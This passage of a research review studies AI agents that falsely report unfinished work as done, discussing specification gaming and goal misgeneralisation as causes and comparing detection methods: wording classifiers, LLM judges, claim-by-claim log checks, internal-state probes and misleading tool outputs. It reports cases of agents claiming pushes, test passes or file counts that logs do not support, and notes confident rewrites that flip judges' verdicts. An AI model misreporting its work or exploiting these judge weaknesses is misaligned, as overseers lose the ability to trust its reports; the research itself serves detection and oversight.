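Smyth and colleagues also consider goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in new situations. Suppose every training task is short enough for the agent to finish. An agent that has learned to do the work and report it accurately will behave just like one that has learned to do the work when it's easy and always report success. Both earn full marks, even from a grader that checks everything. The difference appears only when the agent gets a long or tedious task and stops early.

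Specification gaming requires a grader that rewarded false reports, while goal misgeneralisation requires only that training lacked cases that separated finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. Both explanations predict more false claims on difficult tasks, where the work is harder but claiming success is still easy. METR's finding that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks is therefore consistent with both.

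OpenAI's remedy for o3 doesn't separate the two explanations either. The company trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which both corrected what the grader rewarded and supplied cases in which an honest report differed from a claim of success. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on about 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Without untreated versions of those models for comparison, this result doesn't show whether the remedy helped. The models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped halfway through a possible one.

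Specification gaming currently has more direct support, mainly from OpenAI's account of o3 and the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Nothing rules out goal misgeneralisation, and both could affect the same model. Many training methods also give a whole attempt a single score, so a false sentence in an otherwise good attempt can earn the same reward as the rest.

### Evidence that could decide between them

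Developers could start looking for the cause of false details in their training records. If the cause is specification gaming, the records should contain many attempts in which an agent left work unfinished, reported success and received a high score, whereas goal misgeneralisation would produce few or none. Anthropic used automated summaries to review over a million transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 5, and was surprised by how often the model sounded confident about an answer while being unsure of it. This shows that misleading statements occur during training, but not whether they earned higher scores than honest ones would have.

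Controlled training would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train an agent only on tasks it can finish, with a grader that checks every claim against the log, and then test it on much longer tasks. If a habit of false reporting appeared, rewards for false reports in that training couldn't have caused it, so the result would favour goal misgeneralisation. Researchers could also train two copies of an agent on the same long tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and the other with a grader that also checks the log. If the first copy made many more false claims, specification gaming would be the better explanation.

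An easier test would keep the training the same and change what the agent expects. In half of the runs, researchers could tell the agent that a program will compare its report with the log. An agent that has learned to satisfy a grader should make fewer false claims when it expects this check, while one that has simply learned to report success should change less. The warning might also make the agent work more carefully, so the researchers would have to limit the comparison to reports on unfinished work.

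## Whether the wording of a report gives false claims away

When an agent reports unfinished work as done, its report might read differently from a true one. If so, a reviewer or a simple program could spot the false report without opening the action log. Advani tested this on thousands of closing messages from customer-service agents. Other researchers have measured single cues, such as hedges and length, mostly in models' answers to questions.

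### How the customer-service study defined false success

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In each run, one of eight models (including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) dealt with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. A program then checked whether the system ended up in the state the task required.

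The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for two sets of phrases. The first set contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The second contained phrases that admitted failure or handed the task over, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or "shall I proceed". Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous otherwise.

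| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The method is crude, but its labels matched human judgment in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked. It found 616 false successes. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in its false successes it tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

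These percentages are shares of failed runs, and a reviewer doesn't know in advance which runs failed. The 616 false successes make up about 7% of all the runs that succeeded or falsely claimed to, which is a more useful base rate for someone reading reports of success.

False success was rare in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. In the other two domains, only the agent could change it. Customers who can see that a fix hasn't worked may object before the agent can close the case. But only one domain allowed this, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in other respects, so Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis.

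### A classifier that counts words

Advani then trained programs to tell false successes from true ones using the closing message. The simplest works in four steps:

1. It splits each message into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and keeps up to 30,000 of these terms.
2. It gives each term in a message a value, which is higher if the message uses the term often and lower if many other messages use it too. A common word such as "you" therefore counts for little.
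3. It learns a weight for each term from labelled examples. The weight is positive if the term points towards false success and negative if it points towards true success.
4. For a new message, it multiplies each term's value by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

If *z* is the total, the probability of false success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "refund of" adds 1.2 to the total, "successfully" adds 0.5 and "anything else" subtracts 0.7. The total is 1.0, which gives a probability of 73%. The program calculates this from the wording alone, without checking the database to see whether a refund exists.

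Two classifiers that were more complex did about as well. One combined 300 decision trees, and the other was a small neural language model. The table gives their AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the test held back from training | Word weights | Decision trees | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All runs by one model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
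| All runs of certain tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The airline or retail domain | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Scores fell as the test runs became less like the training runs. A classifier trained on agents from 2024 and tested on the newer ones scored about 0.73, so the words agents use when they falsely claim success also seem to change between generations of models.

### False wording or tasks that tend to fail

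The score of 0.85 on new tasks is some evidence that false reports are worded differently from true ones, but the classifier could have reached much of that score without detecting anything false in the wording.

Part of it could come from recognising the type of company. Telecoms supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a message about a phone line is very likely to be true whatever its style. A program given only whether a run came from telecoms would score about 0.71. It would correctly rank the 43% of pairs in which only the true success came from telecoms. In another 55% it would have to pick at random, and would be right half the time.

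The labelling rule creates another shortcut for a classifier. A false success can't contain a phrase such as "I cannot", but Advani didn't filter true successes this way, and some may contain the phrase because the agent correctly refused a request that the company's rules forbid. A classifier could learn that messages with "I cannot" are never false successes, which is true only because of how the study defined them. The most influential terms in the decision-tree version included "has been", "successfully", "refund of", "I cannot" and "to a human", which closely match the labelling phrases.

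Advani checked for this circularity in two ways. Removing the 30 most influential terms lowered the decision-tree score only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on the whole conversation except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. Advani concludes that the signal is present throughout the conversation and doesn't come only from the labelling phrases.

The checks make a pure echo unlikely, but they don't show that the classifier detects false wording. The first used randomly chosen runs, and the second appears to have done so too. Because many runs attempted the same task, a classifier could learn in training which tasks tend to end in false success, then recognise them from the names or requests in the conversation. This explanation fits well with the finding that a classifier that never saw the agent's closing message did almost as well as one that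 saw only that message.

The scores of 0.66 to 0.70 across domains are therefore a better guide to what wording reveals, because neither the telecoms shortcut nor familiar tasks could raise them. The labelling rule still could. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the word-weight classifier improved to between 0.79 and 0.83, but it may have learned from them which tasks were difficult as well as how agents in that domain write.

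A cleaner test would compare true and false reports about the same task, using only messages that claim completion and contain no refusal. The leaderboard runs could supply these pairs, because different models attempted the same tasks. Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark where the labels don't depend on the agent's prose, but the classifier was given the agents' actions instead of their wording.

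In a preliminary test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. The rewriting changed the classifier's verdict in 20% of cases and the verdicts of two LLM judges in 24% of the cases tested.

### Why LLM judges did worse

A more common approach is to ask another language model whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 runs, split about evenly among true successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge received a run and output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence rating.

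Some versions of the test removed the agent's closing message or all of its prose, and others instructed the judge to work through a checklist or go turn by turn. Another version gave three of the judges the official task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take.

No judge scored above 0.65 in any version at separating false successes from true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.64 when it couldn't see the closing message and 0.58 when it could. Three of the other four judges also did at least slightly better without that message. With the task specification, Sonnet scored 0.63, no better than its 0.64 without the closing message.

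The judges seem to have treated confident closing language as proof of success. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges gave the false success the higher failure score in only 18 to 30 of every 100 pairs. Neither kind of run had completed its task, so a good judge should have marked both as failures, even if it was surer about the runs where the agent admitted failing. A developer who used such a judge to score agents would penalise those that report their failures honestly.

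Confidence alone doesn't persuade a judge, though. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed persuasive reply with no content about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. A false report of success is harder to reject because it includes the right customer, booking and amount.

The judges in this study are also old by now. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records of agents' work. Half of the records contained planted errors, such as a misread tool result. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the best result was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. The test covered errors anywhere in an agent's work, not just in its final claim, but it suggests that newer judges can still miss a lot when they read a record as a whole.

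### What 100 checks would catch

Even an imperfect classifier can help a team decide which reports to check first. At the rate in Advani's data, about 70 of every 1,000 reports of success would be false. The table applies the published results for the decision-tree classifier to 1,000 such reports.

| Reports flagged | False reports caught | False alarms | False reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
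| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

If a team flags 100 of 1,000 reports, a flag raises the chance that a report is false from 7% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 13. Of the 900 unflagged reports, 20 are still false, or about 2%. Flags therefore help a team choose which reports to check when it can't check them all, but they don't justify accepting the other 900 unread.

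The table probably overstates how well the classifier would do on new tasks. Plotting its three rows as a curve implies an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.83 that the same classifier scored on unseen tasks. The triage test therefore seems to have included tasks from the training data. A team using the classifier on unfamiliar tasks would probably miss more than 20.

Advani also reports that flagging 10% of runs caught 72% of false successes with the classifier and only 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes.

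The classifier was still clearly ahead on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. It also took only about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. Combining the two slightly raised the AUROC, from 0.834 to 0.855.

### Confident words

A classifier can weigh thousands of terms at once, but a person reading a report notices only a few features. A confident tone is among the least useful, because agents write "Done" or "All tests pass" after both good and bad work.

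Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, also found that models often stay assertive when they make false factual claims. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests designed to provoke made-up code, and about two-thirds of the fabrications came with no qualification. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, consider confident errors the most dangerous kind because nothing in them prompts the reader to check.

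One result suggests that high confidence could even be a warning sign. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families, when asked how confident they were in their answers, tended to give higher ratings to fabrications than to correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. But the researchers requested these ratings, so the result doesn't show that an agent that writes "definitely" unprompted in a report is more likely to be wrong.

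Emphatic words are also too rare to identify many false claims. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found that most wrong answers were plain statements and only 2.1% contained words such as "definitely".

### Hedges

Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and guessed the rest of the time.

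Across both versions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. About 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers and 40% of those without a hedge. Because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, the AUROC was only 0.56. When the models were wrong, they hedged about as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones, where they had to guess what the question referred to.

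These numbers may also depend on who rates the answers. The two raters agreed poorly on what counted as a hedge until they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

The meaning of a particular hedge isn't stable either. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) ranked models' hedging phrases by how often the answers containing them were correct, and found that the ranking changed from one dataset to another. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also found that models don't use their own uncertainty words consistently across tasks. A reviewer who learns what "probably" means in an agent's bug reports can't assume it means the same in its deployment reports.

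None of these studies tested hedges in completion reports. In Yang and colleagues' case of the plugin that hung, the agent wrote that the plugin "should start normally" and asked the developer to try again. A careful reader could have taken the hedge "should" as a sign that nobody had tested a real start, but the agent also assured the developer that the plugin wouldn't hang.

Hedging is a modest reason to check a claim, but a claim is hardly more trustworthy for being stated confidently. Automatic tools can make confident errors even easier to miss. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting models' errors, and found that the detection methods flagged hedged answers more readily than confident errors. A team that ran such a tool on completion reports might spend its time checking claims that the agents had already marked as uncertain.

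### Exact numbers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that one recurring kind of unsupported claim in agent reports was an exact count, which looks like the result of a measurement. Agents reported that they had "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" when the log contained only a handful of edits and a commit.

These examples show that agents can produce unsupported numbers, but not that claims with numbers are more likely to be false. Wrong quantities made up only 11 of the 339 false or unsupported claims (3.2%) that Yang and colleagues categorized. That figure can't settle the question either, because nobody counted how many true claims contained numbers.

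Qiu and colleagues come closer to a rate. They measured how often different kinds of detail appeared in false statements written by language models, and found that numbers and dates appeared relatively often. But those models were recalling facts about the world, whereas an agent can copy a test count from its tool output. The same measurement on agent reports might or might not show this pattern.

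### Checklists and stock phrases

A list of ticked items can suggest that someone checked each one. None of the studies here compares checklists with ordinary prose, so the likelihood ratio for checklists is unknown. One agent confirmed all 10 parts of a feature before the developer found a missing database column, but this shows only that a complete checklist can be wrong.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, classified 432 pull request descriptions that didn't fully match the code. The most common problem, at 45%, was that the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 19% contained placeholders or generic text, and the researchers advise reviewers to look for stock phrases such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it".

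Leftover text like this is a sensible reason to check the code, since it suggests the agent never finished its description. But Gong and colleagues don't say how often the same phrases appear in accurate descriptions. Looking for leftover text also wouldn't catch a fluent description of a change that doesn't exist.

### Length

Length has the strongest record of any single cue in studies of models' answers. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers to factual questions tended to be longer than right ones. Length alone predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.67 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Mistral model. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for AI interpretations of chest X-rays, although length was useless (0.45) for narrow questions where every answer was short. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share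 of one model's responses containing an error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

Much of this could be because longer responses make more claims. If every claim had an independent 10% chance of being false (an invented figure), a response with 3 claims would have a 27% chance of containing an error, and one with 18 claims would have an 85% chance. This matches the rise exactly, even though the claims in the long response are as reliable as those in the short one.

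So length may help a reviewer choose which report to check without revealing much about any particular sentence in it. Accumulation explains less of the result for short factual questions, where *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model that starts with an error tends to elaborate on it.

For coding agents, Gong and colleagues suggest the opposite, which is to be wary of descriptions that seem too brief for the amount of code changed. Of the mismatched descriptions they classified by hand, 22% left out significant changes. However, the score they used to find mismatches across 23,247 pull requests penalised brevity, so it can't independently show that brief descriptions are worse.

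Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the share of logged actions that a report leaves out. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Reports usually left out many actions, whether or not the work needed correcting. None of these studies measured whether long completion reports contain a higher proportion of false claims than short ones.

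### Repetition of the request

Fabricated claims can echo the user's request, so how closely a report repeats the user's wording may be another sign of falsehood. In the nearest evidence, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents depart from the plan, their reports drift towards it. However, they compared types of action, not the wording of the report and the request.

Repeating the request is probably a weak sign of a false claim, because accurate reports of successful tasks repeat much of the request too. A more promising sign might be a report that only repeats the request, without any detail that had to come from the finished work, such as the date someone signed a lien release.

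Researchers could test both versions on existing data from Yang and colleagues, which include 2,356 labeled claims and the conversations that came before them. The test would compare true and false claims by how much of their content already appeared in the request.

### Disclosed gaps

An agent that writes "I did not open the files in this folder" tells the reviewer specifically where the work is incomplete, which confident wording can't do. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found such admissions in 152 of the 774 reviews that left files unopened. Those reports didn't mislead readers about coverage, but their other claims could still be wrong.

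The absence of an admitted gap is much weaker evidence. The researchers didn't check complete reviews for admissions, but if those reviews contained none, 988 of the 1,140 reports admitted no gap. Of those, 622 (63%) were misleading, compared with 55% of all reports, so a missing admission would raise a reviewer's suspicion only slightly. The true percentage could be somewhat different if some complete reviews did admit gaps.

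The chance that a report without an admission is misleading also depends on the model. On the same assumption, it was 48% for reports from Claude Opus 5 and 77% for those from GPT-5.6 Luna, which rarely admitted a gap.

A developer who wanted more admissions could reward agents for making them, but an agent might then hedge everything, including work it had finished. Yang and colleagues propose a test that would expose this. Evaluators would score three reports of the same record of work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. A good scoring method should prefer the accurate report to the other two. For the plugin, the accurate report would describe the 19-millisecond test with the stand-in program and say that nobody had yet checked a start in the real program.

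## What comparing the report with the action log shows

The wording of a report is weak evidence about whether its claims are true. Comparing the claims with the action log is a more direct test. If an agent reports that it pushed its changes, the log should contain a push. Researchers have tested how well people, simple programs and language models make this comparison, and have found cases where the log itself was misleading.

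### Four mismatches to look for

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims from coding agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions to check whether any logged action supported each one. They judged 36 supported and 63 unsupported. These counts don't show how common unsupported claims are, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules had failed to place.

Most of the unsupported claims described an outcome that no action in the log would have produced. One agent reported "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", but its log contained only file reads, three edits and commands that display the state of the code. By contrast, the log of an agent that reported "Committed merge resolution" contained the merge, a search for leftover conflicts, three edits, a commit and a push.

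These claims and the cases that Yang and colleagues describe suggest four mismatches that a reviewer can look for.

| Mismatch | What the agent reported | What the log contained |
|---|---|---|
| No action that could establish the outcome | "All tests pass" | File reads and text searches, but no test run |
| A count with no record behind it | "Modified 39 files" | A handful of edits and a commit |
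| A result from another version | Production is "deployed and healthy" | A healthy result for an older version |
| A narrow check for a wide claim | The plugin will start without hanging | A test with a stand-in for the real program |

An action missing from the log is the strongest evidence against a claim when only that kind of action could have made the claim true. Changes normally reach a remote copy of a project through a push, so a log without one is strong evidence against a claim that the remote copy was updated. A missing test command is weaker evidence that tests weren't run, because a server may run them automatically after a push. A reviewer has to consider such other causes before treating a missing command as proof.

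A reported count with no matching record in the action log is weaker evidence of a false report, since one command can change 39 files. The project's list of changed files would usually show whether the count is right, but it may not show whether the agent did the work. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip with "7 locations updated". For one of the seven, a chart button, the agent had imported the tooltip's code into the right file but never attached the tooltip to the button. A reviewer who counted changed files would have missed the error.

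A reviewer has to compare version identifiers or times to catch a result from another version. *Assay* (2026) describes software that automates part of this work. It marks a claim as stale when the code behind it changes, and can fail an automated build if a change lacks fresh, reviewed evidence. A result can also come from the right version but the wrong part of the program. In one case, a developer asked for an error message to appear on a card that described a model, but the agent edited a list on the settings page. It then reported that the message would "show inline below the model ID" on the card.

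A mismatch caused by a narrow check is the hardest to spot, because every step in the log may have succeeded. One agent had to keep certain sessions out of a list. It wrote a filter, its tests passed, and it reported that the program "filters out" those sessions. But under one condition, the code stopped before gathering the identifiers the filter needed, so the filter removed nothing. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to ask which conditions the tests covered.

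### Checks that a program can make

Some of these comparisons don't require judgment. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists several that a program can make:

- whether the agent called a named tool, and with what inputs
- whether the tool is absent from the recorded calls
- whether events happened in the stated order
- whether a recorded change appears in the final state

Each piece of evidence must include a usable pointer to its place in the records, or the program rejects it. Claims that need interpretation go to a language model.

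In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a program re-checked ten fixes that agents in a live system had reported. It looked for the named piece of code and the place that was supposed to use it, and four of the ten fixes failed. With so few claims, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Two of the four failed because the claim gave the wrong location for the fix, so a failed check didn't always mean that the fix was missing.

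### What action sequences revealed in AppWorld

Advani tested whether an agent's actions alone can reveal a false claim of success. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks such as sending payments and ordering goods through simulated apps. Agents in AppWorld record "success" or "fail" in a database instead of writing a closing message, and a separate program checks whether they completed the task.

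Advani kept 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. The agent recorded success in 1,425 of them and admitted failure in 454. A classifier received only the names of the agent's requests to the apps, in order. It separated the false successes from the admitted failures with an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks absent from its training data, and 0.86 on runs by model families absent from that data.

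The action sequences that pointed to false claims of success mostly read data without changing anything. For example, an agent might request a list of payments several times and then record success. Repeated attempts to place an order pointed instead to failures that the agent admitted.

This score is much higher than the classifiers of closing messages achieved on new tasks, but it is less useful to a reviewer, who needs to tell false successes from true ones. The test included no true successes, because every run had failed. The two groups differed only in the status that the agent recorded, so anyone who looked at that status could separate them perfectly.

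The same problem affects the comparison with LLM judges. Advani asked three judges whether the agent had completed its task, and none scored above 0.54 at separating the two groups. But every run had failed, so a perfect judge would have marked them all as failures and scored 0.5. The low scores therefore don't show that the judges were poor.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise the app. Among failed runs involving Spotify, 94.5% were false successes, compared with 65.2% for Amazon. Many Spotify tasks mainly require reading data, so the log of a correctly completed task can show no changes.

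Researchers could run a better test on existing data by training a classifier to separate the 1,425 false successes from true ones. The published counts imply that the same agents also produced about 590 true successes, which Advani left out. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer models would be worth adding.

A reviewer can still use the read-only pattern without a classifier. If a task required a change, such as placing an order, and a complete log contains no request that could have made that change, the agent didn't complete the task. This follows from what the task required, however often other agents made the same mistake.

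### Checking each claim separately

FaithDetector, the automatic checker that Yang and colleagues built, examines individual claims instead of judging a whole run. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra and works in four steps:

1. It receives the complete report and the records of the work that came before it. The researchers withhold everything that happened afterwards, such as a developer's complaint.
2. It picks out the claims that someone could check.
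3. It compares each claim with the records. Its instructions cover the four categories of error that the researchers had found in other reports.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with giving the same model the same reports and records and asking, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" On the 2,356 claims settled by hand, FaithDetector's recall was 87% and the plain question's was 60%. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms.

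In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The saved code loaded them only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector identified the difference, but the plain request revealed no clear problem.

FaithDetector could also be too strict. The researchers had accepted the claim about the generated lock file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file after installing the packages.

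The experiment doesn't show which part of the method helped. FaithDetector differed from the plain request in its list of common errors, its claim-by-claim procedure and its required output, and the researchers didn't test these separately. They also used their own judgments as the standard. If they and the detector made the same mistakes, the results would look better than they should.

### Why another model checker did so badly

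Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a language model to check claims against logs, with much worse results. Their checker, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with hand coding on 56% of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The checker's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coder had judged unsupported, and rejected only seven that the coder had judged supported. The table compares the checker with the two methods that Yang and colleagues tested. The counts for those two methods come from their published percentages.

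| | FaithDetector | Plain request to the same model | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad claims caught | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) | 26 of 63 (41%) |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Alarms that were right | 91% | 79% | 79% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 39 | 14 | 2.1 |

The plain request and Haiku both have 79% precision, but an alarm from the plain request is much stronger evidence. Haiku's precision is that high only because almost two-thirds of the claims in its test were unsupported.

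FaithDetector's special instructions can't explain most of the gap, because the plain request had no such instructions and still did far better than Haiku. Several other differences probably contributed:

- **The claims were harder.** Haiku saw only claims that the matching rules couldn't place. Yang and colleagues tested a general sample, which included easier claims.
- **More of the claims were borderline.** When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first allowed a middle category, "partial", 77% of the judgments fell into it. They then required a yes or no. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that the records couldn't settle.
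- **Haiku is a smaller and older model than GPT-6 Astra.**
- **Haiku may have favoured its own family.** Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, and earlier research has found that model judges can prefer output from related models.

The studies don't show how much each difference mattered. Researchers could find out by running both models on both sets of claims with the same instructions. Until then, the likelihood ratio of 39 applies only to one checker on one set of claims, so a team that builds its own checker should first test it against a hand-coded sample.

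Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this, and then drew no conclusions from their checker's verdicts. The checker and the matching rules together had found 35% of all claims unsupported, which the researchers treat as a lower bound because the checker is lenient.

### Finding planted errors with and without the log

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, directly tested how much a checker gains from having the log, which neither of those studies measured. DiscoveryAgent is a system of agents that carries out scientific research and saves a structured record of each step. The researchers took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims, then asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones.

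They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report correctly flagged few claims. If at least half of the claims it flagged had been altered, it caught only about 15% to 18% of the altered claims.

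The quality of the records mattered too. In the same test on two other research agents, auditors did worse even with access to the agents' records. One altered report gave an error rate of 34% instead of 43%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output instead of the main results table. Another altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

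Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Each altered claim had an original version, so the records usually contained something that contradicted it. Many false claims by coding agents go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. The researchers were also testing their own system. Even so, the difference between 0.965 and 0.268 is good evidence that access to the records matters, because the auditor and the altered claims were the same in both cases.

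### Mapping claims to evidence

A long log can contain the right evidence without making it easy to find. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that turns a session into a map, so that a reviewer can start from a claim and work back to the evidence for it. The tool builds the map in layers:

1. It copies the session's messages, tool calls and outputs, and keeps links to the original records.
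2. It groups related records, such as a command and its output, into one piece of evidence. Files, tables and plots get their own entries.
3. It groups the pieces of evidence into phases, such as inspecting, editing and testing.
4. It adds labelled links between them. For example, one link might show that a command *produces* a file, that a change is *checked by* a test, or that a result *supports* a claim.

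In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the function's tests passed, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and wrote another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, but the map showed which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard. Reviewers need this information to see when a report claims more than the tests checked.

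The paper gives two demonstrations but doesn't measure accuracy. A program copies the records, but a language model decides how to group them and which links to draw. A "supports" link is therefore another model's judgment, and could be as lenient as Haiku's verdicts. The tool keeps the original records available so reviewers can check the links.

### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach uses the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes as it processes text. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on this state. The probe combined the state at the first step, over the few steps before the report, and at the report itself. The study collected 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models, used some to train and tune the probe, and tested it on the rest. In 940 of the 3,210 runs, the agent reported success but had failed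 to do the task as required.

The probe scored AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored no higher than 0.84. Adding the full log helped the judges surprisingly little. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.78 to 0.80 when given the final answer and the task's files, and 0.72 to 0.81 when also given the full log. Xu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in a full log distracts a judge.

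The probe may have been partly detecting broken tasks rather than false reports. All the false reports came from tasks where the researchers had restricted the tools or made the required file unavailable, while many of the honest reports came from tasks where everything worked. Removing the first step, when the agent had barely started, lowered the score for every model, which fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues think the first step matters because it contains the original request. Testing the probe only on the broken tasks, where some agents admitted failure and others didn't, would help show whether it detects false reporting.

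The researchers also used the probe to prompt corrections. When it signalled a high risk of a false report, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct the report. The share of false reports fell by an average of 41 percentage points across two models and three sets of instructions. For Gemma 3, under instructions not to give up, it fell from 58% to 18%. The experiment had no comparison group in which agents reviewed their work without a signal from the probe, so the review alone might have produced much of the improvement.

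Most reviewers couldn't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal states. Companies that run their own models could.

### When the log is incomplete or misleading

All methods that rely on the log assume it accurately describes what happened. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a case where it didn't. A research assistant for a historical archive had a tool that returned at most 20 documents. A search for the year 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't mention the limit. If an agent had reported 20 matching documents, its report would have agreed with the log but been wrong.

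Jeffries then tested how such wording affects checkers. Three models judged false answers against two versions of the same tool output, one that omitted a limitation and one that stated it. Thirty of the answers concerned the extent of a search, the number of results or the precision of an estimate. All three models accepted all 30 with the incomplete output and rejected all 30 with the clear output. The answers were identical in both conditions, so the tool's wording caused the change.

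Asking a better question wasn't enough to fix the problem. In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had written themselves, the checkers gave these verdicts:

| What the checker had | Asked "Is it supported?" | Asked "Is it correct?" |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output only | Accepted 96% | Accepted 98% |
| Tool output and the missing facts | Accepted 61% | Accepted 0% |

The checkers needed both the missing facts and a question that let them use those facts. A reviewer who has only the log is in the situation shown in the top row of the table.

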